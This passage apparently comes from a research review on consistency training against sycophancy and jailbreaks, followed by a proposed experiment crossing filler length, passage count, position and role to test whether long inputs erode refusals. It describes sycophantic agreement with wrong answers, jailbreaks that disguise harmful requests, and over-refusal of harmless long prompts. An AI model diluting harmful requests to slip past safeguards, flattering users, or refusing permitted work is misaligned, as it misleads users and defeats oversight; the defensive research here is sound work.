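Developers could also train a model directly to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Both start with pairs of prompts that differ only in something the model should ignore, such as the user's guess at the answer to a factual question.

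One method trains the model to give the altered prompt the same answer it gave to the plain prompt. The other trains on activations instead, penalising the squared difference between the two prompts' activations at the final tokens they share. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. Training on answers worked better against *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get round a model's safeguards.

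*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also treats a lost refusal as a failure of invariance. Its method trains a model to refuse a disguised request as it would refuse the plain one.

Neither paper alters prompts with neutral filler, but the method would need little change to do so. Each pair would contain a request alone and the same request with a long report attached. Some pairs should use harmless requests, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse any long prompt.

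This approach has limits. The training target is the model's own answer to the plain prompt, so if the model wrongly refuses a question about killing a frozen program, it will learn to refuse that question in long prompts too. Matching activations would also help little when the filler comes last, because the plain and padded prompts would then share almost no text at the end. For translation, the model would have to be trained to treat the harmful passage as it does in the plain prompt and translate everything else.

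### A test that crosses count, filler, position and role

Most of the experiments so far varied one or two properties of the input and left the others tied together. A fuller test could use harmful passages of about 100 words and vary four things:

- **Count:** one passage, or four different ones.
- **Filler:** none, 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 words.
- **Position:** the harmful material at the start, in the middle or at the end.
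- **Role:** the request, text to translate, an unused search result or a demonstration.

With these values, the amounts of filler allow three useful comparisons:

| Comparison | Harmful words | Total words | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage, filler from 0 to 32,000 | 100 | 100 → 32,100 | 100% → 0.3% |
| One passage → four, filler at 32,000 | 100 → 400 | 32,100 → 32,400 | 0.3% → 1.2% |
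| One passage in 8,000 → four in 32,000 | 100 → 400 | 8,100 → 32,400 | 1.2% |

If only the share matters, the last comparison should show no change. If only length matters, the middle one should show almost none.

Every input also needs a harmless version of the same length, with each harmful passage replaced by a safe one on the same topic, so that recognition of harm can be distinguished from general caution.

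What to record depends on the role:

| Role | What to record |
|---|---|
| Request | Whether the model refuses |
| Text to translate | How much of the passage, and of the other text, appears in the translation |
| Unused search result | Whether the reply answers the question, and whether it repeats the passage |
| Demonstration | Whether the model refuses a new harmful question and a new harmless one |

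For search results, every set should include a passage that answers the question.

Position applies only when there is filler, so each count has ten combinations of filler and position. Two counts, four roles and two versions bring the total to 160 conditions. With 400 passages per condition, each model would produce 64,000 responses. A single comparison between two conditions would have a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points.

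The filler should be ordinary text, chosen without using any of the guards being tested. People should take particular care to check relevant filler beforehand. Hadeliya and colleagues point out that it can give an agent hints about its task, or raise refusals if it discusses something like fraud. Anyone tuning a threshold, segment size or steering strength should use passages and filler that are not used in the test.

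The judge also needs to be shielded from filler, since automatic classifiers proved unreliable on Chu and colleagues' mixed inputs. For a translated report, it would be safer to give the judge only the part that corresponds to the harmful passage, then have people check a sample from every length without knowing how much filler the model received.
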